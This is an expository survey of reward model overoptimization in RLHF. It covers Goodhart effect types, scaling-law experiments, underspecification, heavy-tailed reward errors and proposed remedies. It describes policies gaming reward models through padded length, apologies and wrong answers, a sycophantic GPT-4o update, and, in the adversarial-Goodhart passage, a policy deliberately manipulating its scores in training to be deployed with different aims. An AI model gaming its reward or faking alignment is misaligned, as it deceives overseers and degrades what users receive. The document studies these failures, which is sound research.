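# What remedies for reward model overoptimization reveal about its cause

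## Reward model overoptimization and the kinds of Goodhart effect

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. Training produces too many responses for people to judge them all, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. At first, the responses improve as their scores rise. Past some point, the scores keep rising but the responses stop improving or get worse.

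Reward model overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The *proxy reward* is the score from the learned reward model, and the *gold reward* is the score that researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. The *policy* is the language model under optimization, and the *reference policy* is the model it started from. Strictly, overoptimization is the regime in which gold reward falls as proxy reward keeps rising.

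Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing them to varying degrees against a reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. A more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything a user told it, then withdrew it three days later. In *Lecture 9* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert treats this as overoptimization in production and notes that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics.

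### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the procedure in three steps. Labelers first write example responses, and the developers finetune a pretrained model on them. Labelers then rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on all the pairs in each ranking. Finally, the developers optimize the finetuned model against the reward model. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned from fairly noisy judgments.

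The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been swapped for one that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. What ties that number to the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still gives as a simple and widely used choice. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

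P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by three points has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices labelers made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability.

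Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and researchers have to pick a zero by convention (Stiennon and colleagues set the average human-written summary at 0). The loss constrains only the scores of responses in the dataset, so the score of an unfamiliar kind of response depends on how the network generalizes.

### Best-of-n, PPO and KL divergence

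The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the language model's weights, and raising n applies more optimization.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, usually through proximal policy optimization (PPO) in this literature. The policy generates a response and the reward model scores it. PPO makes the response's tokens more likely if the score is higher than a separate estimator predicted, and less likely if it is lower. It also limits how far the policy can move in any one update. Stiennon and colleagues, and later the InstructGPT team, subtracted from the reward a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, partly to keep the policy from producing text too different from what the reward model had seen in training.

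Researchers measure that drift as a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Take responses from the optimized policy π, compute for each one the logarithm of how much more likely it is under π than under the reference policy, and average:

KL = average over responses y from π of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means the optimized and initial policies are identical. At one nat, the optimized policy's responses are about 2.7 times as likely, on geometric average, as they were under the initial policy.

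For best-of-n there is no need to measure anything, because a formula gives the answer:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible responses are ranked by proxy reward, an ordinary sample is equally likely to land at any position u from 0 (the bottom) to 1 (the top). The best of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Increasing n sixtyfold, to 60,000, adds only about four nats, for a total of about 10.

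This formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, but many papers used it as an exact equality. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats) however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when each individual response is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat. Long free-form text usually meets that condition, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also concludes that the true value almost reaches the bound for language models. The older results therefore mostly hold, and are most doubtful where prompts have short, predictable answers.

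### The synthetic gold-model design

Measuring how true quality changes with optimization takes a great many human judgments, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treating its scores as the true quality. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back 10,000 pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000, at sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and measured how the gold score changed.

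The outcome was a curve that rises and then turns down. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the reference policy's gold reward to zero, they fitted two formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how steeply gold reward climbs at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the optimized policy is worse than the initial policy. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently and peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The paper acknowledges that this formula cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

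The best-of-n formula has some credibility because it correctly predicted new data. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They had less success modeling the proxy reward, which looked roughly linear in d, though a straight line did not fit it well. This poor fit causes a difficulty discussed below.

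The square root has some theoretical basis. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K can raise the average by more than σ√(2K). Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, which gives a limit of 3.4 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 1,000 by the gold reward itself would gain about 3.2. A perfect reward model would therefore produce a curve nearly straight in d, the square root of the KL divergence, so the bend must come from the proxy's errors.

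KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though. PPO moves much further from the reference policy for the same gain in reward, because a policy can change in many ways without affecting either reward model's score. The two methods look far more alike when their results are plotted against proxy reward instead. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, although only two sizes were compared. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

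The averages hide a good deal of disorder. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| n | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
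| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer appears at n = 10, but heavier optimization replaces it with a tornado. In the last row, the gold model rates the pothole above the sponge, which few people would. The gold model is also a learned reward model and makes its own mistakes, which this design treats as truth.

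The method's main limitation, which its inventors acknowledged, is that it measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. In a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, leogao thought it plausible that most of the difficulty lay in the second gap. The gold model and the proxies also both descend from GPT-3, and the experiment cannot detect any preference they share.

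Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in September 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The 2022 experiment used only clean labels, but in some of the new runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which flipped about a third of them.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A curve that turns down shows that the proxy fails under optimization pressure, but not how it fails. To explain how, Gao and colleagues used an existing classification. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separated four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can go wrong, and Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defined them more formally.

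In the **regressional** Goodhart effect, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, and selecting for a high proxy value selects for both. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person in a crowd is unlikely to be its best player. Suppose a thousand responses differ a little in quality and a reward model scores each with a random error. The highest-scoring response will probably be good, but its score will probably be too high. The effect appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical, so no choice of proxy eliminates it.

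**Extremal Goodhart** can occur when extreme proxy values arise only in circumstances unlike those in which the proxy was found to work. For example, the tallest person on record had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a version in which the proxy was always a simplification, good enough over the observed range, from one in which the relationship itself changes outside that range. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy optimized against it will keep lengthening answers past the point where it helps. In other experiments in the same setting, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

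In **causal Goodhart**, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does nothing for the goal, as when someone takes up basketball to grow taller. Similarly, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy learns to write longer answers that contain no more information. This problem doesn't depend on extreme length, since even padding a short answer to medium length would be useless.

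Garrabrant's test for the causal Goodhart effect is that it disappears when one selects cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce them. Best-of-n only selects, so on a strict reading only reinforcement learning, which changes how responses are produced, should show it. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, as a generalization of the regressional kind, and expect the two to look the same in their data. Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis partly supports this usage, because it treats selection under a misread causal structure as a regressional or extremal problem.

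**Adversarial** Goodhart occurs when another agent, with its own goals, exploits someone's reliance on the proxy. For example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height. With a reward model, the agent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its scores, for instance by writing text the reward model scores highly during training so that it is deployed with its different aims intact. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this because they judged their 2022 models too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were capable of them.

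The classification drew early criticism. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that Goodhart's law was not really about ordinary regression to the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say the kinds often occur together, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to identify them from a graph.

### Reading the two coefficients

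Gao and colleagues tried to measure regressional Goodhart by working out what noise alone would produce. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy reward. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, so gold reward should too, but with a smaller slope. They therefore take the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. The difference is what matters here, since α itself mostly reflects how much the optimization achieved.

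Noise of this kind can make gold reward rise less than expected, but it can never make it fall. When gold reward does fall, Gao and colleagues favor extremal Goodhart as the explanation, in which the relationship between the two rewards weakens as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. They therefore interpret β as mostly extremal. As support, they note that β shrinks as the reward model grows, which would make sense if larger models generalize more robustly.

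The first half of this argument assumes that the proxy reward is linear in d, which was the fit that failed. The second half is proved for noise that is normally distributed or confined to a narrow range, and the paper allows that noise of some other shape could also account for the decline. Later work on heavy-tailed errors has developed that possibility, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a regime in which the error has a heavier tail than the goal and further optimization lowers the goal. A falling curve is therefore decent evidence against simple noise but much weaker evidence for extrapolation in particular.

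A more basic objection came from a commenter on the LessWrong post, who did not see why Goodhart effects should be "so neatly" separable but had no example ready. One example would be a reward model that overvalues length slightly among ordinary responses and badly among very long ones. That single flaw would flatten the early part of the gold curve, lowering α, and bend the later part, raising β. In reply, leogao mostly conceded the point. He thought that some part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly, where the noise meets the conditions of the proof, but that "the rest is a bit blurry."

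The shape of the curve does not identify the cause. The effects of interventions might be better evidence, because different mechanisms require different remedies. Garrabrant argues that against purely regressional error, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, and the only real improvement is a more accurate proxy. Against extremal error, it is better to settle for a high score within the familiar range. Gao and colleagues similarly predicted from their curves that retraining the reward model at intervals during optimization should reduce the loss they attribute to β and leave the regressional part unchanged. Since 2022 researchers have tried that remedy and many others, usually to find out whether they work. If the effect of a remedy depends on the cause of the failure, their results may also help explain why reward models fail.

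## The view that reward models fail by guessing outside their training data

One explanation of overoptimization, the *extrapolation account*, attributes it to gaps in the preference data. Labelers compare responses from the reference policy or similar models, and those comparisons cover a small part of what a language model can write. Optimization then moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. The labels don't determine the scores of such responses, so different reward models score them differently. Some of these scores are too high, and optimization favors the responses that receive them.

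High accuracy on held-out comparisons offers little protection against overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that is accurate on average can still produce a poor policy, because optimization concentrates on the regions where the model's errors are large. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a gap between the reward model's loss when predicting preferences between responses from the policy that supplied its training data and its loss on responses from the optimized policy. A developer could measure this gap by collecting new preference labels on the optimized policy's responses. A large gap wouldn't prove that the reward model fails by guessing outside its training data, because optimization selects responses with inflated scores, and the model could do worse on these even if they closely resembled its training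 data.

### Underspecification

The claim that each reward model fills the gap in its own way has a more general form. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on other data. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified. Both (3, 7) and (9, 1) satisfy it, but x − y is −4 for the first and 8 for the second.

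Suppose that in every labeled pair the more accurate response was also the more polite one. One reward model might learn to score accuracy and another politeness, and both would do equally well on held-out pairs. Their rankings would differ only once a policy began to write polite falsehoods.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong behavior. For example, one image classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model on those images would have to use it. Models trained identically except for their random seeds should share a failure if it is structural, but vary if it comes from underspecification. One test is therefore to train several such models and check whether they fail alike. D'Amour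 and colleagues ran this kind of test on models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found underspecification in all of them.

### Twenty-five reward models

Several of the same researchers later ran the test on reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. The researchers then finetuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

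Held-out accuracy hardly distinguished the 25 models. On TL;DR, the task of summarizing Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points for any task or size. Eisenstein and colleagues then used one model at a time to choose the best of n summaries and had the others score its choices. The average scores for the largest models were:

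| Model scoring the chosen summary | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 1.31 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 1.25 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 1.16 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

When choosing the best of 64 summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same one only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run. All the models had learned from the same preference labels, so the labels cannot explain the disagreement. The labels only partly determined the scores, and pretraining determined some of the rest. The problem persisted in larger models. At the smallest size, scores from models from other pretraining runs showed about 80% of the gain measured by the model that chose the summaries. At the largest size, they showed 76%.

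This is good evidence of underspecification but weaker evidence that extrapolation causes overoptimization. If reward models' scores became less reliable with further optimization, the confirmed share of the gain should shrink as n grows. For the largest models, it was about 76% at both n = 2 and n = 64. Simple, normally distributed noise would produce a constant share like this. The share may also have stayed constant because best-of-n barely tests extrapolation at these values of n. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from the reference policy, and the KL divergence at n = 64 is at most about 3.2 nats.

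Reinforcement learning moves the policy further. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps on TL;DR and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly under a weak KL penalty, and was substantially lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. The extrapolation account predicts this growing disagreement, but it could also arise because optimization may make a policy's responses to a given prompt more alike in quality. Reward models with errors of constant size will agree less about the ranking of nearly equal responses.

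### Coverage and pessimism

The theoretical case for this view comes from research on learning from a fixed dataset. The usual advice there is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of an option more when the data contain less information about it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that learning from preference data can succeed with pessimism and fail without it.

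They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. The reward model estimates the weights by the usual training method, known as maximum likelihood. Their proof uses four possible responses, with true weights of −1 on feature 1 and 0.1 on feature 2:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
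| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The dataset has n comparisons. All but one are between A and B, and the last is between B and C. Since A and B differ only in feature 2, comparing them gives no information about feature 1, and the estimate of its weight depends only on the comparison of B with C. The labeler should choose C, but under the Bradley–Terry model chooses B 27% of the time. When that happens, the estimated weight on feature 1 is positive, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward picks A or B, which are at least one point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B can't correct the mistake, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

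The pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from each estimated score:

pessimistic score = w·x − c √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

The vector x contains the response's features, and w contains the estimated weights. The matrix Σ measures how thoroughly the comparisons tested each combination of features, and c shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For A and B, the penalty stays about the same size as n grows, because only one comparison tests feature 1. For D, the penalty shrinks toward zero, so with enough data the method chooses D.

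Although D never appears in the dataset, the data cover it, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B. A new response can therefore be covered, as long as the comparisons carry information about its features. The guarantee requires the data to cover only the features of a good policy, and the pessimistic method then comes close to matching that policy. If the data don't cover the best responses, the method may settle for worse ones that are covered.

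Real reward models don't have a short list of fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest using a KL penalty instead.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show where that substitute fails. When preference data come from other models, as they often do, a policy can stay near the reference policy and still produce responses the data don't cover. They study methods that train the policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). In their example, the dataset covers the best of three responses well but contains a bad response only once. If their rewards differ by one point, the bad response has a 27% chance of winning the comparison, and if it wins, training raises its probability. They prove that in such cases DPO and several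 related methods lose more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. For DPO, this holds at every strength of the KL penalty. A good response that appears rarely may also lose by chance, and training then damages a model that already favored it.

These proofs show that poor coverage can cause failure, but not that it usually does. They also depend on an unlucky label, so they involve noise as well as coverage. If the labeler in the four-response example had correctly chosen C over B, the ordinary method would have found D. Unlucky labels cannot fully explain overoptimization, since Gao and colleagues still saw it in 2022 with error-free labels. Underspecification could explain their result, because even error-free labels don't determine the scores of unfamiliar responses.

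### What the account predicts about remedies

If this view is right, the responses that exploit a reward model should lie outside its training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and a policy that exploited this until training collapsed. The paper also finds clear differences between the hidden states (the network's internal activations) of overoptimized and normal responses. These differences don't show that the overoptimized responses lie outside the reward model's training data.

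New labels on the current policy's responses should help more than an equal number of labels on the kinds of response already in the dataset. In the four-response example, a second comparison of B with C would help more than any number of comparisons of A with B. Larger reward models should help insofar as better pretraining improves their guesses, which is roughly how Gao and colleagues explained why β shrinks with size.

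*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Its remedy retrains the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to existing comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. The retrained model was more accurate on the current policy's responses, and the policy reached a higher final reward than with standard PPO. This supports a shift in the distribution of responses as a cause of overoptimization, but it fits less well with the view that the reward model is guessing outside its training data. Reweighting can help only if the dataset already contains relevant comparisons, which suggests that the original reward model had some evidence about these responses but fitted it poorly.

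On this view, removing a spurious feature should achieve little by itself. The developers of the apologizing policy could have stopped rewarding apologies, but the scores of other unfamiliar responses would still have been arbitrary, and further optimization would probably have found another kind of response that the reward model overrated. If removing one or two features were enough to stop gold reward from falling, that would be strong evidence against this view. The view makes a less definite prediction about bounded rewards, because a cap limits what the policy can gain from one greatly inflated score but doesn't separate good unfamiliar responses from bad ones.

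On this view, penalties for disagreement should work, because independent guesses rarely coincide. If several reward models score familiar responses alike and unfamiliar ones differently, subtracting the spread of their scores will steer the policy back toward familiar responses. The early evidence for pessimism in general is mixed. Rashidinejad and Tian's method beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark, but it combined pessimism with a technique for revising doubtful labels. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard robust method, which optimizes for the worst case among plausible rewards, reached a lower peak gold reward than plain PPO. The prediction is hard to refute, because pessimism can penalize good unfamiliar responses along with bad ones, and a defender of the view can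 always blame a failed penalty on poor calibration.

The prediction about disagreement also assumes that reward models guess differently, but they may all learn the same bias, such as favoring length. Eisenstein and colleagues saw summaries double in length for this reason. Ensembles reduced overoptimization in their experiments but did not prevent such failures, which they attribute to the policy reaching regions where all the reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner." A penalty based on disagreement would not penalize these responses, though one based on distance from the training data still could.

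## The view that optimization selects for noise in the reward

The *noise account* can explain overoptimization even if the policy never writes anything unfamiliar. It is based on the regressional Goodhart effect, in which the highest-scoring responses score well partly because of their quality and partly because of large positive errors in the reward. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so "noise" here means the spread of errors across different responses. The simplest version of the account assumes that these errors are independent of response quality.

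### What independent error costs

Suppose that the proxy reward is X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected gold reward at a given proxy score s is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of X with the proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance is Var(X) and the proxy's variance is Var(X) + Var(Z):

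E[X | proxy = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the slope is two thirds. The proxy's standard deviation is √1.5, or about 1.22, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The response with the highest proxy score out of 100 therefore has an expected proxy score of about 3.07, of which about 2.05 is gold reward and 1.02 is error. Selecting with a perfect reward model would give an expected gold score of 2.51, so the noise removes about a fifth of the possible gain.

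More optimization widens the gap between the proxy and gold scores but doesn't lower the gold score. With 10,000 responses, the one with the highest proxy score has an expected proxy score of 4.72 and an expected gold score of 3.14. Even a very high proxy score remains evidence of high quality, because a moderately high gold score combined with a moderate error is more likely than a large error alone. For example, a response with a proxy score of 3 is about 400 times as likely to have a gold score of 2 and an error of 1 as to have a gold score of 0 and an error of 3.

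For this reason, Gao and colleagues attributed the decline they observed to something other than simple noise. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves that many other kinds of independent error cannot cause a decline under best-of-n either. If the gold reward has upper and lower limits and the error has a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upward), more samples never lower the expected gold reward. Normal, logistic and Laplace errors all have log-concave densities.

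Much of the evidence fits this simple model. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, a constant share of the gain remained when other reward models scored the outputs. Aouad and colleagues likewise found that reward optimization resembled choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons. The noise account needs a different kind of error to explain a falling curve as well.

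### When very large errors are not rare enough

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. One example is an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If a response scores 100, its error is 98 if its gold reward is 2, and 100 if its gold reward is 0. The first error is only about 8% more likely than the second, so the score gives almost no information about quality. Moderate scores are still informative, so gold reward rises at first, but under heavier selection it falls back toward the average for ordinary responses.

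The fall in gold reward can begin at a larger n than an experiment tests. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 samples and errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails become lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, gold reward began to fall at every correlation between proxy and gold reward that they tried. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually return to the average in that case too.

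Heavy tails also weaken the usual protection against drift, which is to limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a reward model whose scores for the reference policy's responses have a heavy tail and a finite average. It proves that for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes when the divergence is small, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the gold reward stays near its starting value. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the gold reward.

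The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above it to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities within the groups above and below t. Each boosted response scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. If p is the probability that the reference policy exceeds t, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t)/p). With c = 10 and the 1/t³ tail from above, the costs are:

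| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row. The policy produces the overrated responses less often from row to row, but their scores rise enough to compensate. In the last row, the gold reward can rise by at most 0.02 standard deviations, according to the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for normally distributed gold rewards. A larger c raises the proxy reward further, and a higher threshold brings the divergence back down. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at any of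 these thresholds.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and in practice the policy would never sample a response with a probability of one in a billion billion. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. In that case, once the proxy reward is large, a policy may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other responses get worse.

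### Weak, strong and benign effects

Whether a heavy-tailed error does harm also depends on the gold reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call a Goodhart effect *weak* when further optimization becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful. When the error is independent of the gold reward, they find that the outcome depends on which of the two has the thicker tail. If the gold reward does, responses with extreme scores are usually extremely good, so further optimization still helps.

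Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define the terms by where the gold reward ends up. An effect is *benign* if gold reward still reaches its maximum even though proxy and gold become uncorrelated among the top scorers. It is weak if gold reward stays short of its maximum, and strong if gold reward falls to its minimum. A curve that rises and then returns to its starting level is therefore strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. The main cases are:

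| Gold reward | Error | Gold reward under ever harder selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Normal, independent | Approaches its maximum | Gui and colleagues |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | Levels off above the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Bounded | Power law, independent | Rises, falls and returns to the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail, independent | Eventually suffers from further selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
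| Normal | Normal, correlated with gold, with smaller variance | Grows without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential | Power law, larger for worse responses | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

In one example of the fourth case, the harm begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million. In the last case, a lighter error tail makes gold reward fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the cases where error is independent of quality. So when error depends on quality, tail thickness alone doesn't determine the outcome.

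### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because nobody uses random tokens as a reference policy.

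Because sampling rarely produces extreme scores, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best ones had only modest scores and were extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03 points, which is far less reward for that much divergence than the theorem requires.

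These measurements cover the whole score rather than its error alone. A light-tailed score is still good evidence of a light-tailed error, because an independent heavy-tailed error would usually make the score heavy-tailed too. Sample size is a more serious limitation. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the result of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of the gold reward. A defect affecting one response in a million would thus be nearly invisible in a sample of 16,000, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning might still learn to exploit it.

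Some indirect evidence suggests that the error in reward models does not have very heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, for a bounded goal with power-law error, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can do harm even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues agreed with one another much less closely than that, yet picking the candidate one model scored highest still raised the scores from the other models, even with 64 candidates, where only the top 1.6% is kept.

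Optimization may itself create heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies policies that attack a reward model by searching for unusual token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and gold reward rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can punish large increases in the probability of rare outputs more severely, reduced both effects. These results are consistent with the 2024 measurements, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, and the attacks produce text quite different from that policy's. A tail can also be heavier than a normal distribution's without being heavy in the theorem's sense, and an exponential tail is one example.

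*Take Goodhart Seriously* is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the error distribution, and a harmful Goodhart effect is therefore a plausible default. This is a fair warning about human preferences, but it doesn't apply to experiments with a gold reward model, where researchers can subtract the gold score from the proxy score and examine the errors directly.

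### What the account predicts about remedies

If different reward models make independent errors, averaging their scores is an effective remedy. Averaging five models would cut the error variance in the example from 0.5 to 0.1 and raise the expected gold score of the best of 100 responses from 2.05 to 2.39. Majka and El-Mhamdi recommend combining several proxies for this reason.

If errors are normal and equally variable for every response, conservative aggregation should do no better than averaging, because the spread of the models' scores carries no information about the error in their average. Subtracting the spread would penalize responses at random. Heavy-tailed errors change this prediction, because taking the minimum discards one model's enormous overestimate, while averaging only dilutes it. A clear advantage for conservative aggregation would be evidence against normal, equally variable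 errors, but not against every version of the view that optimization selects for noise.

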